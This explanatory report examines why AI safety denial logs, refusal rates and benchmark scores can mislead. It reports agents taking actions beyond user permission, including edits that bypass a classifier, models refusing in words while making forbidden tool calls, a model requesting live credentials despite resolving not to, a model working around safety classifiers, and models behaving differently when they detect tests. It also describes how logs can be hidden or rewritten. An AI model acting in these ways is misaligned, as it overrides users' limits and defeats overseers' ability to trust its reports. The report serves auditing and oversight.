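The second stage removes about 95% of the false denials, but the classifier then misses more than twice as many dangerous actions. The number of log entries also depends heavily on when the program writes them. If nearly all the 10,000 calls were harmless, a log of first-stage flags would have about 850 entries, while a log of final rejections would have about 40.

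With both rates, a reader can estimate what share of the denials in a log are correct. If 10 of 10,000 actions are dangerous, the classifier would stop about 8 of them and also reject about 40 harmless actions, so roughly one denial in six would be correct. This estimate is rough because the 17% comes from so few cases, but a reader could not make it at all from a deny rate alone.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but treated something the user said as permission. For example, a user might ask an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) without saying that it may overwrite the project's history. A denial log doesn't record these misses because the classifier approved the actions.

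#### Edits that skip the classifier

A classifier's error rates don't cover actions that never reach it. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode from the outside with 128 tasks in software operations. Each task made the user's goal clear but left open how much the agent could touch or how risky the action was. The agents took 253 actions that changed something, and 36.8% of these were file edits inside the project folder, which auto mode allows without running the classifier.

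BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* gives the counts behind the study's rates. Combining the two produces this breakdown:

| | Reached the classifier | Skipped it | All actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 160 | 93 | 253 |
| Exceeded the user's permission | 91 | 51 | 142 |
| Exceeded it and rejected | 27 | 0 | 27 |
| Within the user's permission | 69 | 42 | 111 |
| Within it but rejected | 22 | 0 | 22 |

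A denial log of this test would have 49 entries, 22 of them mistaken denials. Auto mode let through 115 (81%) of the actions that exceeded the user's permission, even though its deny rate of 30.6% of evaluated actions might look like vigilance. Of those 115 actions, 51 never reached the classifier.

Full coverage would have helped only a little, because most of the problem was the classifier's judgement on ambiguous tasks. The classifier caught about 30% of the excessive actions it evaluated. At that rate, it would have caught about 15 of the 51 edits it never evaluated, and the overall miss rate would have fallen from 81% to about 70%.

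Missing coverage mattered most in tasks that involved cleaning up leftover files and records, where auto mode missed 92.9% of excessive actions. When the expected command-line tool was unavailable, agents instead edited the files that held the system's state. Exempting edits to ordinary source code is reasonable because people can review them later, but that reason is weaker for files whose contents take effect before anyone reviews them.

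Ji and colleagues point out that their 81% doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately chose ambiguous tasks. Their test also predates the classifier changes Anthropic announced in August 2026.

#### Users' own rules

Users' permission settings also affect which actions the classifier checks. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users in June 2026 had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking, and 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks. Auto mode ignores rules broad enough to allow arbitrary code, since the commands they allow would otherwise skip the classifier. A company that moved its staff from the bypass mode to auto mode would see classifier denials rise from zero because the classifier would be checking actions it hadn't checked before.

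An administrator can also lower the classifier's denial count while keeping the same protection. Anthropic's configuration guide explains that Claude Code applies an organisation's own deny rules before the classifier. If an administrator adds a rule against a command that the classifier used to reject, the command is still blocked, but the block no longer counts as a classifier denial.

### How log settings change the record

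A checker's settings determine what reaches the log, even when it examines every action. SELinux is a useful example because its documentation explains these settings in detail, and newer systems for AI agents have similar settings.

#### Hidden denials

SELinux policies can contain "dontaudit" rules, which leave an action forbidden but stop the system from logging the denial. Red Hat explains that programs often probe for more access than they need, and that logging every harmless probe would fill the log. But an administrator may then find no record of why a program doesn't work. The command `semodule -DB` temporarily turns these rules off so that the system logs these denials.

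Permanently turning off SELinux's dontaudit rules, which keep certain denials out of the log, is rarely practical. Fedora Project's *Reduce the amount of "dontaudit" rules pertaining to unlabeled_t* notes that doing so usually floods the log with harmless denials. It proposes removing many of the rules that cover unlabelled files, because they can hide useful clues. Removing them would increase the number of logged denials without changing which actions SELinux permits.

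Some denials are missing from the log because another system refused the request first. Linux checks ordinary file permissions before SELinux, and if those permissions refuse access, SELinux makes no decision and logs no denial.

#### Denials that didn't happen

SELinux normally runs in enforcing mode, which blocks actions that its policy forbids. In permissive mode, it allows those actions but still logs them as denials. Administrators can make the whole system or a single program permissive, usually to find a fault or to develop rules for new software.

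Red Hat prints log records from a web server that tried to use a file with the wrong label. SELinux's message contains the word "denied" in both enforcing and permissive mode. An accompanying record has "success=no" in enforcing mode, where SELinux blocked the access, and "success=yes" in permissive mode, where the access went ahead. Someone who searched the log for "denied" would count two denials, although SELinux had stopped only one action.

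The two modes also log repeated denials differently. In permissive mode, SELinux logs each distinct denial only once, according to Red Hat's *Changing SELinux to permissive mode*. The Fedora Project says this mode reports only the first violation by a given confined program on a given object. If a program tried the same forbidden access 500 times, enforcing mode could log 500 denials and permissive mode one. But permissive mode can add entries, because a program that would have stopped at its first denial carries on and may attempt other forbidden actions.

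Web firewalls have an equivalent called detection-only mode. When the firewall can't parse a request's contents, the recommended settings for ModSecurity, in a copy that CentOS hosts, advise rejecting the request in blocking mode but only logging a serious alert in detection-only mode. A malformed request therefore causes an alert in both modes but is stopped only in blocking mode.

AI agent systems now offer the same choice. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* explains how a company can see what a new rule would do to real traffic before enforcing it, which is a sensible way to avoid breaking people's work. AWS evaluates trial rules alongside active ones and reports their results separately, so a single call can have a real "allow" and a trial "deny". A dashboard that added the two sets of denials together would count some allowed actions as denied.

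#### Entries in another log, or in none

The choice of model provider can also determine where a block appears. Redpanda's *Review Blocked Requests* (2026) describes a gateway that applies safety rules to requests from agents and other software. When the gateway evaluates a rule itself, its audit log records the request as "Denied" along with the name of the rule. When Amazon's Bedrock service applies the rule instead, the block isn't linked to the rule in the audit log, and the operator has to check the request's transcript. If a company moved its traffic to Bedrock, its audit log could stop showing blocks linked to its rules even though the rules still worked.

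The same gateway rejects a request if it can't complete the check, for instance because a password for the checking service has expired. An analyst who counted all failed requests as denials would see denials surge during such a fault. With Azure's filter, which let requests through when it was down, the analyst would see denials drop during a similar fault.

A busy system can lose whole log entries. Open Policy Agent is a widely used program that decides whether other software may do something. Its *Decision Logs* documentation describes the reporting as best-effort and says the program may remove some details from an entry that is too large. According to its configuration reference, the program drops old entries when its temporary store is full, and operators can limit how many decisions are logged per second. If the store held 10,000 entries and the program made 50,000 decisions between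 two uploads, 40,000 entries would be lost. Such losses are most likely when traffic is heaviest, which may be during an attack.

Some operators keep only a random sample of log entries to save space. If they keep one in ten and disclose it, a reader can get a fair estimate of the total by multiplying the count by ten, although rare events may not appear at all. The checker still examines every action, unlike the firewall's sampling mode, which lets half the traffic through unexamined.

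### Refusing in words while making the call

A model's written reply and its tool calls are separate outputs, so a model can decline a request in words and still make the tool call that carries it out. A judge that reads only the reply will label the response a refusal. If no permission system blocks the call, the action log will show no denial.

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) looked for this in six models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-4.7, Grok 4.1 Fast and Kimi K2.5. They gave the models simulated tools in six fields, including medicine and finance, and asked for things that each field's rules forbid, such as confidential patient records. They ran each request under three conditions: with no extra instruction, with an instruction to check that requests were proper, and with an instruction that encouraged tool use. The full experiment, including harmless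 requests for comparison, produced 17,420 usable results.

All six models sometimes refused in writing after attempting a forbidden call. GPT-5.2 did so most often when encouraged to use tools, with 211 of its 266 written refusals (79%) accompanying a forbidden call, compared with 7% for Claude. The instruction to check requests reduced the number of such cases, but 219 remained across the six models.

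The researchers describe the refusal and the call as simultaneous, but they scored only the model's final message, which came after all its calls had ended. Some models may therefore have fetched the records and then decided not to share them. In a third of the planned runs, a permission system also blocked forbidden calls, so the final message may only have reported that access had failed. In either case, the written refusal is not reliable evidence that the model did not try to fetch the records.

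The study also compared a log-only mode with real blocking. Blocking made no detectable difference to how often models attempted forbidden calls. This was almost inevitable, because one attempt was enough to count and the models learned that blocking was on only after a call had failed. But blocking did reduce the harm from leaked data. With no special instruction, it cut the share of runs in which personal data appeared in the reply by between 6 and 31 percentage points, depending on the model. Two logs could therefore show violations in about the same share of runs even if one system leaked much more data than the other.

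In its reasoning during one run, Claude identified an attempt to manipulate it and resolved not to help bypass security. It then decided to go ahead and let the access controls determine what the user could see. It requested four sets of live passwords and keys. The permission system blocked the requests, so the log correctly showed denials. In log-only mode, the same calls would have succeeded.

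Without special instructions, Claude attempted forbidden calls in 20% of runs, compared with 67% to 79% for the other models. But Claude made no tool calls in 74% of its runs. Among runs with at least one call, each of the six models avoided forbidden calls in only 11% to 24%. A low number of violations may therefore mean that an agent uses its tools less, which is safer but also less useful.

#### Refusal and call in the same turn

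Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, avoided the problem of timing by looking for a refusal and a tool call in the same turn. They tested seven small open models on 296 harmful requests, each with the address of a relevant web page and a tool that could fetch it. When a harmful request led to a tool call, the model also wrote a refusal in that turn 33.6% of the time. The share ranged from zero for Mistral 7B to 46.6% for Mistral Nemo.

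The tool only read saved pages, so these calls did no damage themselves. Fetching a page is also a much smaller step than making a payment. But on average across the models, 74.5% of the harmful requests for which the model fetched the page were followed by a harmful answer.

#### Refusal in chat, call with tools

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, asked whether a refusal in chat predicts what a model does when it has tools. They wrote 2,304 prompts in sets of three, covering finance, healthcare, education and law. Each set presented the same request as a chat message, a task with tools, and a task with tools and added pressure to comply. Half the sets contained harmful requests. The last two columns cover only the harmful requests that the model had refused in chat.

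| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Unsafe call with tools | Unsafe call under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75% | 52% | 66% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 11% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 10% |

Qwen and Llama refused about the same share of harmful requests in chat, but Qwen was more than twice as likely to make an unsafe call for a request it had refused. A buyer who compared only their chat refusal rates would miss this difference.

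The refusals and the tool calls came from separate runs, so the table doesn't show models contradicting themselves within one reply. The prompts for the tool runs also named specific tools, which may explain some of the difference. The models produced the calls, but nothing carried them out. Command R's figures are low partly because it seldom used tools. It called one for only 11% of harmful requests and 40% of harmless ones, and every call it made for a harmful request was unsafe.

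Gupta and colleagues also examined a pattern of internal activity that earlier research had linked to refusing. In four of the five models, the pattern was weaker when tools were available, and in all five a weaker pattern was associated with more unsafe calls. Restoring the pattern to the level seen in chat prevented 13% to 34% of unsafe calls in four models. It prevented 90% in Gemma, mostly by stopping the model from calling any tool. The pattern seems to have more effect on whether a model acts than on whether it picks a safe action.

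Training a model to refuse in writing can still reduce harmful tool calls. Nawal and colleagues trained their seven models on written refusals, with no tool calls in the training examples. In three models, harmful calls fell by 20, 55 and 62 percentage points, and these models kept using the tool for nearly all harmless requests. The other four began to avoid or misuse the tool even on harmless requests. The researchers tried one training method, once per model, so the result is preliminary.

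A tester can't tell from separate totals for refusals and forbidden calls how often a model does both on the same request. If a model refuses half of all harmful requests and makes a forbidden call on half, it could be doing both on anywhere from none of the requests to half of them. To measure the overlap, the tester has to record the reply and the calls together for each request.

A model's reply can be harmful even when the model makes no tool call. Mistral 7B fetched the page for only 23 of the 296 harmful requests. It answered the other 273 from what it already knew, and 176 of those answers were harmful. A log of only tool calls would miss these answers and make the model look very safe.

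## How test sets, denominators and test conditions shape the published figure

To turn logged denials into a percentage, someone has to choose a denominator and a time period. In a test, they also choose which prompts to send and which filters to leave on. Reasonable people make these choices differently, and the same events can produce figures that differ by a factor of 100.

### One week of blocks, five percentages

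Suppose 1,000 people use a service for a week. They send 40,000 requests over 4,000 sessions, and a filter blocks 600 of the requests. In 360 of those blocks, a program was resending something the filter had already blocked. The 600 blocks occur in 120 sessions held by 60 people. Of the 40,000 requests, 800 are about biology, and the filter blocks 480 of those.

| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
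| Blocked requests ÷ all requests, ignoring resends | 0.6% |
| Blocked requests ÷ all requests | 1.5% |
| Sessions with a block ÷ all sessions | 3% |
| People who met a block ÷ all people | 6% |
| Blocked biology requests ÷ all biology requests | 60% |

All five figures are accurate. A company worried about annoying its customers would naturally quote the first, but a biologist deciding whether to subscribe needs the last.

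The block rate per session also depends on how long sessions are. If every request has a 0.2% chance of being blocked, about 2% of ten-request sessions will contain a block, compared with 18% of hundred-request sessions. If a company's customers started giving its agent longer jobs, the session rate would rise even though the filter treated each request as before.

### What Anthropic's percentages are percentages of

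When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it told users that the safeguards "trigger, on average, in less than 5% of sessions". The numerator includes every session in which a classifier triggered, so, like Gusto's 10%, the figure mixes correct and false denials. Because Anthropic published the figure on launch day, the data came from before general release, and early testers may have made different requests than the public would.

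The average also doesn't show which users were affected. Anthropic later explained that it had deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. Suppose every biology session triggered a classifier, as did 2% of other sessions. If biology made up 2% of all sessions, the average would be just under 4%, even though biologists would lose access to Fable 5 in every session about biology.

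Over a longer period, more people encounter a fallback at least once. If every user had a 5% chance of a fallback in each session, 64% of them would encounter one within twenty sessions. The real share is probably well below that, because fallbacks cluster among people who work on biology or security, but it could still be much larger than the published "under 5% of sessions". That figure also did not cover the hidden safeguard of June 2026, which caused no fallback.

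Raw totals of blocks can change over time even when the filter doesn't. Anthropic temporarily suspended access to Fable 5 after its launch, and a daily count of blocks would have dropped to zero during the suspension.

Anthropic's August figure uses a different denominator. The company reported that, in its testing, an update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across its products. That is a percentage of the earlier biology-related fallbacks, so the effect on the share of sessions with a fallback depends on how many there were. Suppose 4% of sessions had a fallback, with one in each. The update would lower that rate to 3.15% if biology caused a quarter of the fallbacks, and to 1.45% if it caused three quarters.

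The 85% is also an average. Most of the improvement was meant for everyday health questions, such as how to read a lab result. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, so a virologist might have noticed little difference.

Logan Kelly reports on the blog of the software vendor Waxell that the cybersecurity safeguards released with Fable 5.1 in September produce 60% fewer false positives. This figure can't be compared directly with the 85%, which covers all biology fallbacks, including correct ones. To calculate a drop in false positives, someone has to decide which blocks were mistakes. The session figure from June describes rules that Anthropic has since changed at least twice.

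Very small percentages also depend on the denominator. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 reports that the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions during internal use. A completion is a single model output, and an agent may produce hundreds of them in one job. At 200 completions per job, 0.01% of completions could affect as many as 2% of jobs.

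### Which prompts go into the test

Which prompts are tested can matter more than which denominator is used. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the fallback rates independent testers encountered varied widely by benchmark, reaching 100% on ProgramBench. Anthropic's figure for ordinary sessions was under 5%.

The same choice also affects averages over several tests. HELM Safety, a public leaderboard from Stanford University, averages five tests. Three test harmful requests (HarmBench, SimpleSafetyTests and AnthropicRedTeam), one tests social bias (BBQ), and one mixes harmful prompts with harmless lookalikes (XSTest). The first and last columns below come from Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025), and the middle column is calculated from its scores.

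| Model | HarmBench | Average of the other four | Average of all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98% | 98.25% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92% | 98.25% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65% | 98.00% | 91% |
| Grok 4 | 40% | 94.75% | 84% |

Grok 4 is 58 percentage points behind GPT-5 on HarmBench, but only 14 points behind in the published average, which also includes four easy tests. Without HarmBench, the average gap would be under four points. These models are a year old, but averaging can still hide an alarming result on one test.

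Scores from tests with the same name can measure different things. According to Stanford AIMS's *HarmBench* page, HELM sends each harmful request directly and grades the reply with its own classifier. The original HarmBench applies 16 attack methods to the requests and grades the replies with a different classifier. A vendor could truthfully quote a high "HarmBench score" from the direct version to a buyer who assumes the test included attacks.

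Stanford AIMS, a research lab, marks its HELM data for HarmBench and XSTest as saturated, which generally means that most models now score too close to the top for the test to separate them. A new model can score very well on a saturated test without being any safer than its rivals.

Developers have long been free to choose their own tests. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) described the safety results that developers published as covering a "relatively narrow and idiosyncratic set" of benchmarks. It cited a review that counted 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, of which developers and others had used only 12 to evaluate leading models by March 2024. To address this, HELM Safety ran the same five tests on every model it evaluated. This makes models easier to compare, but a model's rank still depends on which five tests Stanford picked.

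### Filters, attacks and longer conversations

Testers also have to decide whether a block by the provider belongs in a model's refusal rate. Ubicloud, a cloud-computing company that publishes its own safety tests, leaves blocked prompts out of the denominator and reports them separately. Suppose a provider blocks 40 of 100 harmful prompts and the model refuses 30 of the other 60. The refusal rate is 50% by Ubicloud's method, but 30% if the blocked prompts stay in the denominator without counting as refusals. The denial rate, which counts both blocks and refusals, is 70%.

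The first figure is the best evidence about the model, and the last is the best evidence about the service. But in Ubicloud's method, the filter probably removes the most blatant prompts, which the model would also have been most likely to refuse, so the 60 that remain are a harder test than the original 100.

A test that sends each request in a single message can't show what happens when a user persists. At the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic reported that an outside partner had sent harmful cybersecurity requests in single messages, with and without 30 publicly known techniques for getting round safeguards, and that the model had complied with none. An internal test was harder for the model, because an automated attacker had 400 turns to complete a short task and could rewind whenever the system blocked it. Anthropic reported only that Fable 5 resisted better than its earlier models in that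 test, although it had seen no attacks succeed on more complex and realistic tasks.

An attacker's persistence can change how models rank as well as their scores. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems*, a 2026 report on 15 models, found that the models ranked differently in longer conversations than in single-message tests. Cisco suggests manually reviewing any model whose attack success rate differs by more than 15 percentage points between the two conditions. This is a sensible rule for a buyer, since either figure alone would mislead when the gap is large.

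### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

The Safety Index that Artificial Analysis launched on 1 December 2026 deals with several of these problems. It combines five evaluations, four of them adapted from the public tests FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench. The company wrote the fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, to test whether refusals hold up against common techniques for bypassing them.

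The index covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use, and it compares harmful requests with harmless ones of the same type, so it captures something close to a harm gap. The two results go into a mean that gives refusals more weight. If this were an ordinary weighted average, the formula would be:

score = w × refusal rate on harmful requests + (1 − w) × answer rate on harmless requests

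With w at one half, the score would be Youden's J on a different scale. A larger w gives more weight to refusing harmful requests, so it favours strict models. Suppose one model refuses 80% of harmful requests and answers 95% of harmless ones, while another refuses 96% and answers 66%. With equal weights, the first model scores higher, by 87.5 to 81. If w is two thirds (an invented value), the second scores higher, by 86 to 85.

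Favouring refusal is defensible for requests with no innocent explanation. It would be much harder to justify for the protein-design prompts in RefusalBench, where a refusal might obstruct medical research. A buyer whose staff do such research should look at the two rates separately.

Artificial Analysis also separates blocks by the API from refusals by the model. Two services might both deny 95% of harmful requests, one because its model declines them and the other because a filter catches them. A customer who uses the second model through another company, with different filters, can't assume that 95% of harmful requests will still be denied.

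Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' own services, with whatever filters those include, but runs open-weight models, which anyone can download, on its own machines without filters. It aims to simulate what a motivated attacker could do, and an attacker who downloads a model would have no reason to add a filter.

This is the right comparison for somebody worried about misuse by the public. It may not suit a hospital choosing a chatbot, which might run an open model behind a commercial filter, a combination the index doesn't test. If an open model scores 20 points below a proprietary one, the difference may come partly from the proprietary service's filters and partly from the two models' training. Counting API refusals separately from model refusals helps to distinguish these causes on the proprietary side.

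The index leaves out areas where the right answer depends on judgement or context, such as bias, manipulation and data privacy. Artificial Analysis lists harmful tool calls as future scope, so a good score is weak evidence that an agent with access to a company's systems is safe. Artificial Analysis describes this version as a starting point and plans to add subtler harms and more sophisticated attacks.

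### How many things eight benchmarks measure

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested, on 192 models and 5,255 prompts, whether good results on eight safety benchmarks amount to eight separate pieces of evidence. Two of the four researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute.

Item response theory is a statistical method that examiners use to compare people who have answered different questions. It treats each model as a candidate and each prompt as an exam question, and estimates the chance that the model gives the reply the benchmark rewards:

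chance of a rewarded reply = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the prompt's difficulty, and a is the prompt's discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates models with ability just below b from those just above it. "Ability" is a technical term, so a model that refuses everything has very high ability on a benchmark of harmful requests.

The researchers estimated each model's ability on each benchmark and looked for groups of benchmarks on which the same models did well, using the 134 models with complete scores. Three underlying factors explained 77% of the variation between models, whereas one explained only 47%.

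- **Refusal strictness** covers three benchmarks of harmful requests, HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB. The hard part of OR-Bench, which rewards answering harmless requests, sits at the opposite end of the same factor. Ability on it had correlations of −0.67 to −0.77 with ability on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench.
- **Truthfulness** covers TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and Do-Not-Answer, another set of harmful requests. It has practically no correlation with strictness (0.01).
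- **Contextual harm** covers AdvBench, a set of plainly harmful instructions, and Health-ORSC, a set of health questions. It has a moderate correlation with strictness (0.65).

Models' abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench have a correlation of 0.89, so a developer that reports both is largely reporting the same result twice. Models that refuse more harmful prompts also tend to refuse more harmless ones, so an average of several such benchmarks mostly rewards strictness. Truthfulness is almost unrelated to refusal, so a high refusal rate is not evidence that a model tells the truth.

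The third factor is less secure. Only AdvBench and Health-ORSC, of the eight, use phrase matching as their judge, so what they share may partly come from that method. One of the statistical checks also favoured two factors, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that they can't cleanly decide between two and three.

The study also found that three sets of 25 prompts, under 2% of the whole collection, were enough to estimate the three factors. For strictness, the ranking from 25 chosen prompts had a correlation of 0.94 with the full ranking. Picking 25 prompts at random still gave 0.90, so the prompts left out are also informative but mostly repeat one another. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026), a separate study of six safety benchmarks, needed only about 1% of the prompts on some of them when a program chose each prompt based on the model's earlier replies.

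A developer that uses 5,000 test prompts may know little more about its model's rank than one that uses 75. Large sets are still needed to find rare failures. If a model gives dangerous help on 1% of harmful prompts, a random set of 25 will miss the problem 78% of the time.

### When a model recognises a test

All these figures reflect a model's behaviour in use only if it behaves the same way in tests. Test prompts are often recognisable because many are public and most lack the clutter of a real conversation. A model that has learned to be especially careful when it seems to be under evaluation would refuse more in tests than with customers.

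How much a test overstates the refusal rate depends on how often the model detects that it is being tested. Suppose it identifies 60% of the harmful prompts as tests and refuses 98% of those, but refuses only 80% of the others. The measured refusal rate will be 90.8%. In ordinary use, if no prompts look like tests, the rate will be 80%, so 20% of harmful requests will get through, compared with 9.2% in the test.

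Fonseca Rivera and colleagues examined whether an outsider could detect a model acting more cautiously because it was being evaluated. The researchers told models they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, then gave them 196 HarmBench prompts. In some runs the instruction applied to every prompt, and in others only to the kind of harm the model handled worst or only when a certain phrase appeared.

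A blanket instruction to be cautious raised the typical model's estimated ability by 1.69 units. If a model normally refused a prompt of average discrimination (a = 1) half the time, an increase of that size would raise its refusal rate on that prompt to 84%. A single instruction can therefore substantially change a refusal score without any change to the model.

The first detection method looks for odd patterns, such as a model refusing requests that most models answer while answering ones that most refuse. It caught 90% of the runs with caution on one kind of harm and 97% of those with a trigger phrase, but only 35% of those with blanket caution, because a uniformly cautious model looks like an ordinary strict one. A second method, which compares a model's ability with an earlier estimate, caught 84% of the blanket-caution runs. It requires an earlier estimate that the caution hasn't distorted,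 and nobody has one for a model that has behaved this way in every test since its release.

The first method also raises false alarms, since the researchers chose a threshold at which it flags 10% of ordinary models. If 5 of 100 models were selectively cautious and the method caught 90% of them, it would flag four or five correctly and nine or ten by mistake. About two thirds of the flags would be wrong, so a flag justifies a closer look but is far from proof.

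The experiment shows that such behaviour would often be detectable, but not how common it is, because the models were instructed to act differently in tests. A model that had learned to do this by itself might also hide it better.

There is much less evidence about unprompted changes. *Saying "for AI safety research" made models refuse more* describes a small 2025 experiment in which four Claude and Gemini models were asked to rewrite 100 harmful queries as safe ones of similar length and technical level. Some of the models refused this harmless task more often when the request included the phrase "for AI safety research".

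That fits the idea that signs of a test make models more cautious, but the phrase may have sounded like an excuse. Students who mentioned authorisation in the cyber defence competition also met more refusals, and they weren't testing anything. The refusals in the 2025 experiment were also false denials, so they don't establish that test recognition inflates refusal rates on harmful prompts. To measure that, researchers would need to send the same harmful requests with signs of a test, without them, and with an equally unusual phrase unrelated to testing.

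### When the count becomes a target

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people are rewarded for improving it. A denial count is easy to inflate. A developer can broaden a filter's rules until it blocks every mention of a virus, and the log will fill up with blocked requests for help with schoolwork.

A model's test score can rise without any change to the model. Suppose a model refuses 60% of 200 difficult harmful prompts. If its developer adds 300 easy ones, of which the model refuses 99%, the refusal rate rises to 83.4%. Dropping a hard test has the same effect. Without HarmBench, Grok 4's average on HELM Safety would have been 95% instead of 84%.

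Adding harmless prompts makes it harder to raise the score by refusing more, but doesn't remove the incentive. If refusals carry two thirds of the weight in the average, a developer can raise the score by making a model stricter on all requests, as long as it loses fewer than two points on harmless requests for each point it gains on harmful ones. The same change could lower J.

Developers can also train models towards a test. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026) describes Model Risk Bench, a set of tools that NVIDIA released on the same day as the Safety Index. Developers can use the tools to evaluate their models against shared definitions of risk and fix the weaknesses they find with targeted training. The definitions come from a taxonomy that the index also uses. NVIDIA, which makes its own models, developed that taxonomy with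 Microsoft.

It is legitimate to train a model to refuse requests that everybody agrees it should refuse. But a model trained on the same categories that the index tests may improve more on the index than on harms outside those categories. Hiding test prompts from developers partly guards against this. Scale AI wrote more than 1,010 adversarial prompts for FORTRESS and released only 500, so it could compare a model's results on the public and private prompts. A much better score on the public prompts would suggest that the model had learned those particular prompts.

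Deliberate inflation means changing the rules, the prompts or the denominator to improve the figure. The public evidence shows that this would be easy, as the single instruction in the experiment on cautious models illustrates, but it does not show that any particular developer has done it. The selective reporting that Kaiyom and colleagues described in 2024 could have come from a wish to look good, or from each team using the tests it already had.

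Anthropic's announcements don't suggest that it was padding its denial counts, since it presented large cuts in blocks as improvements. A company selling a product has a reason to make denials look rare, and "under 5% of sessions" does that better than a rate for biologists would have. The same company may want a high refusal rate in its safety report, and it can report both a high rate there and a low one in its advertising by changing the denominator.

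Ordinary drift is much better documented. The question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade for the journalist at Understanding AI, who got a normal answer to it within days. By August, blocked biology requests went to Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8. OpenAI's switch to safe completions, which Yuan and colleagues described, would also have changed any count of refusals as a side effect.

A provider can also change the model behind an unchanged name. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues showed that outsiders can often detect this. They sent 500 prompts to each of 16 services and, by comparing the replies with earlier ones, correctly identified 13 of the 14 distinct models. The method can show that something has changed but not why, and a developer's motives would appear only in its internal records.

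A reader can guard against both drift and inflation by asking for the new system's score on the old prompts, with the same judge and filters. In the example with 300 added prompts, that score would still be 60%.

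## How to show that a denial log is complete and unaltered

Any calculation from a denial log, including a comparison of a new figure with an old one, assumes that the log is accurate. An outside checker has to establish that nobody changed, removed or invented an entry, and that the system logged every event it should have. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) explains that financial auditors likewise run separate tests for whether recorded events happened and whether any events are missing.

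| What the checker wants to know | What can show it |
|---|---|
| Nobody changed an entry | A hash chain or Merkle tree, if an outsider holds a recent hash |
| Nobody removed an entry | The same, for entries older than that hash |
| Nobody invented an entry | Cryptography can show who signed an entry and that nobody slipped it in later, but not that the event happened |
| The system logged every event | A second record that somebody else keeps |

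Cryptography can protect log entries after the system writes them, but it can't show that the entries were true to begin with or that the system recorded every denial.

### Hash chains

A hash function turns any text into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, a tiny change gives a completely different one, and nobody can feasibly find two texts with the same hash. In a hash chain, the system calculates each entry's hash from the entry's content and the previous entry's hash. Here is a chain of four entries, with invented four-character hashes (real ones usually have 64 characters).

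| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00, biology request blocked | 0000 | a41c |
| 2 | 09:05, delete command rejected | a41c | 7e90 |
| 3 | 09:07, cyber request blocked | 7e90 | 2bd8 |
| 4 | 09:12, delete command rejected | 2bd8 | f365 |

If someone changes "rejected" to "allowed" in entry 2, a checker who recalculates that entry's hash gets, say, 51fa instead of the stored 7e90. If the stored hash is also changed to 51fa, it no longer matches the "previous hash" in entry 3. Deleting entry 2 leaves a similar mismatch, because entry 3 then refers to a hash that is no longer in the log.

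But if someone deletes entry 4, entries 1 to 3 still form a valid chain. Someone who can write to the whole log can also change entry 2 and recalculate every later hash, producing a chain with no mismatches. Someone outside the company can detect both changes if they have a recent hash from the original log. If an auditor received f365 at 09:15, neither the shortened log nor the rewritten one will reproduce it. Anything logged after 09:15 stays unprotected until the auditor receives another hash, so a company that sends one every hour can still rewrite up to an hour of entries.

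A system can also mix a secret key into each hash, so that nobody without the key can recalculate the chain. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tested a chain like this with 500 attempts at five kinds of tampering, such as editing, deleting and reordering entries, and detected them all. However, none of the five kinds removed entries from the end, and the simulated attacker didn't have the key. A company that keeps its own denial log has the key, so the result is good evidence that the chain reveals tampering by an intruder, but not tampering by the company.

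Several recent designs for AI agents therefore send hashes to outside systems. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) periodically commits its chain to a blockchain, and *aiAuthZ* (2026) supplies its latest hash so that operators can store it in an outside system that doesn't allow changes. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) explains that if a company runs a tamper-evident log entirely within its own systems, whoever checks the log still has to trust the company.

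### Merkle trees

Proving that an old entry is still in a log that uses a plain hash chain can require recalculating every later hash. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) proposes a faster method based on Merkle trees, which combine hashes in pairs until only one, the root, is left.

```
           root
         /      \
      H12        H34
     /   \      /   \
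   h1     h2  h3     h4
```

Here h1 to h4 are the hashes of the four entries, H12 is the hash of h1 and h2 together, H34 is the hash of h3 and h4 together, and the root is the hash of H12 and H34 together. The checker needs to store only the root.

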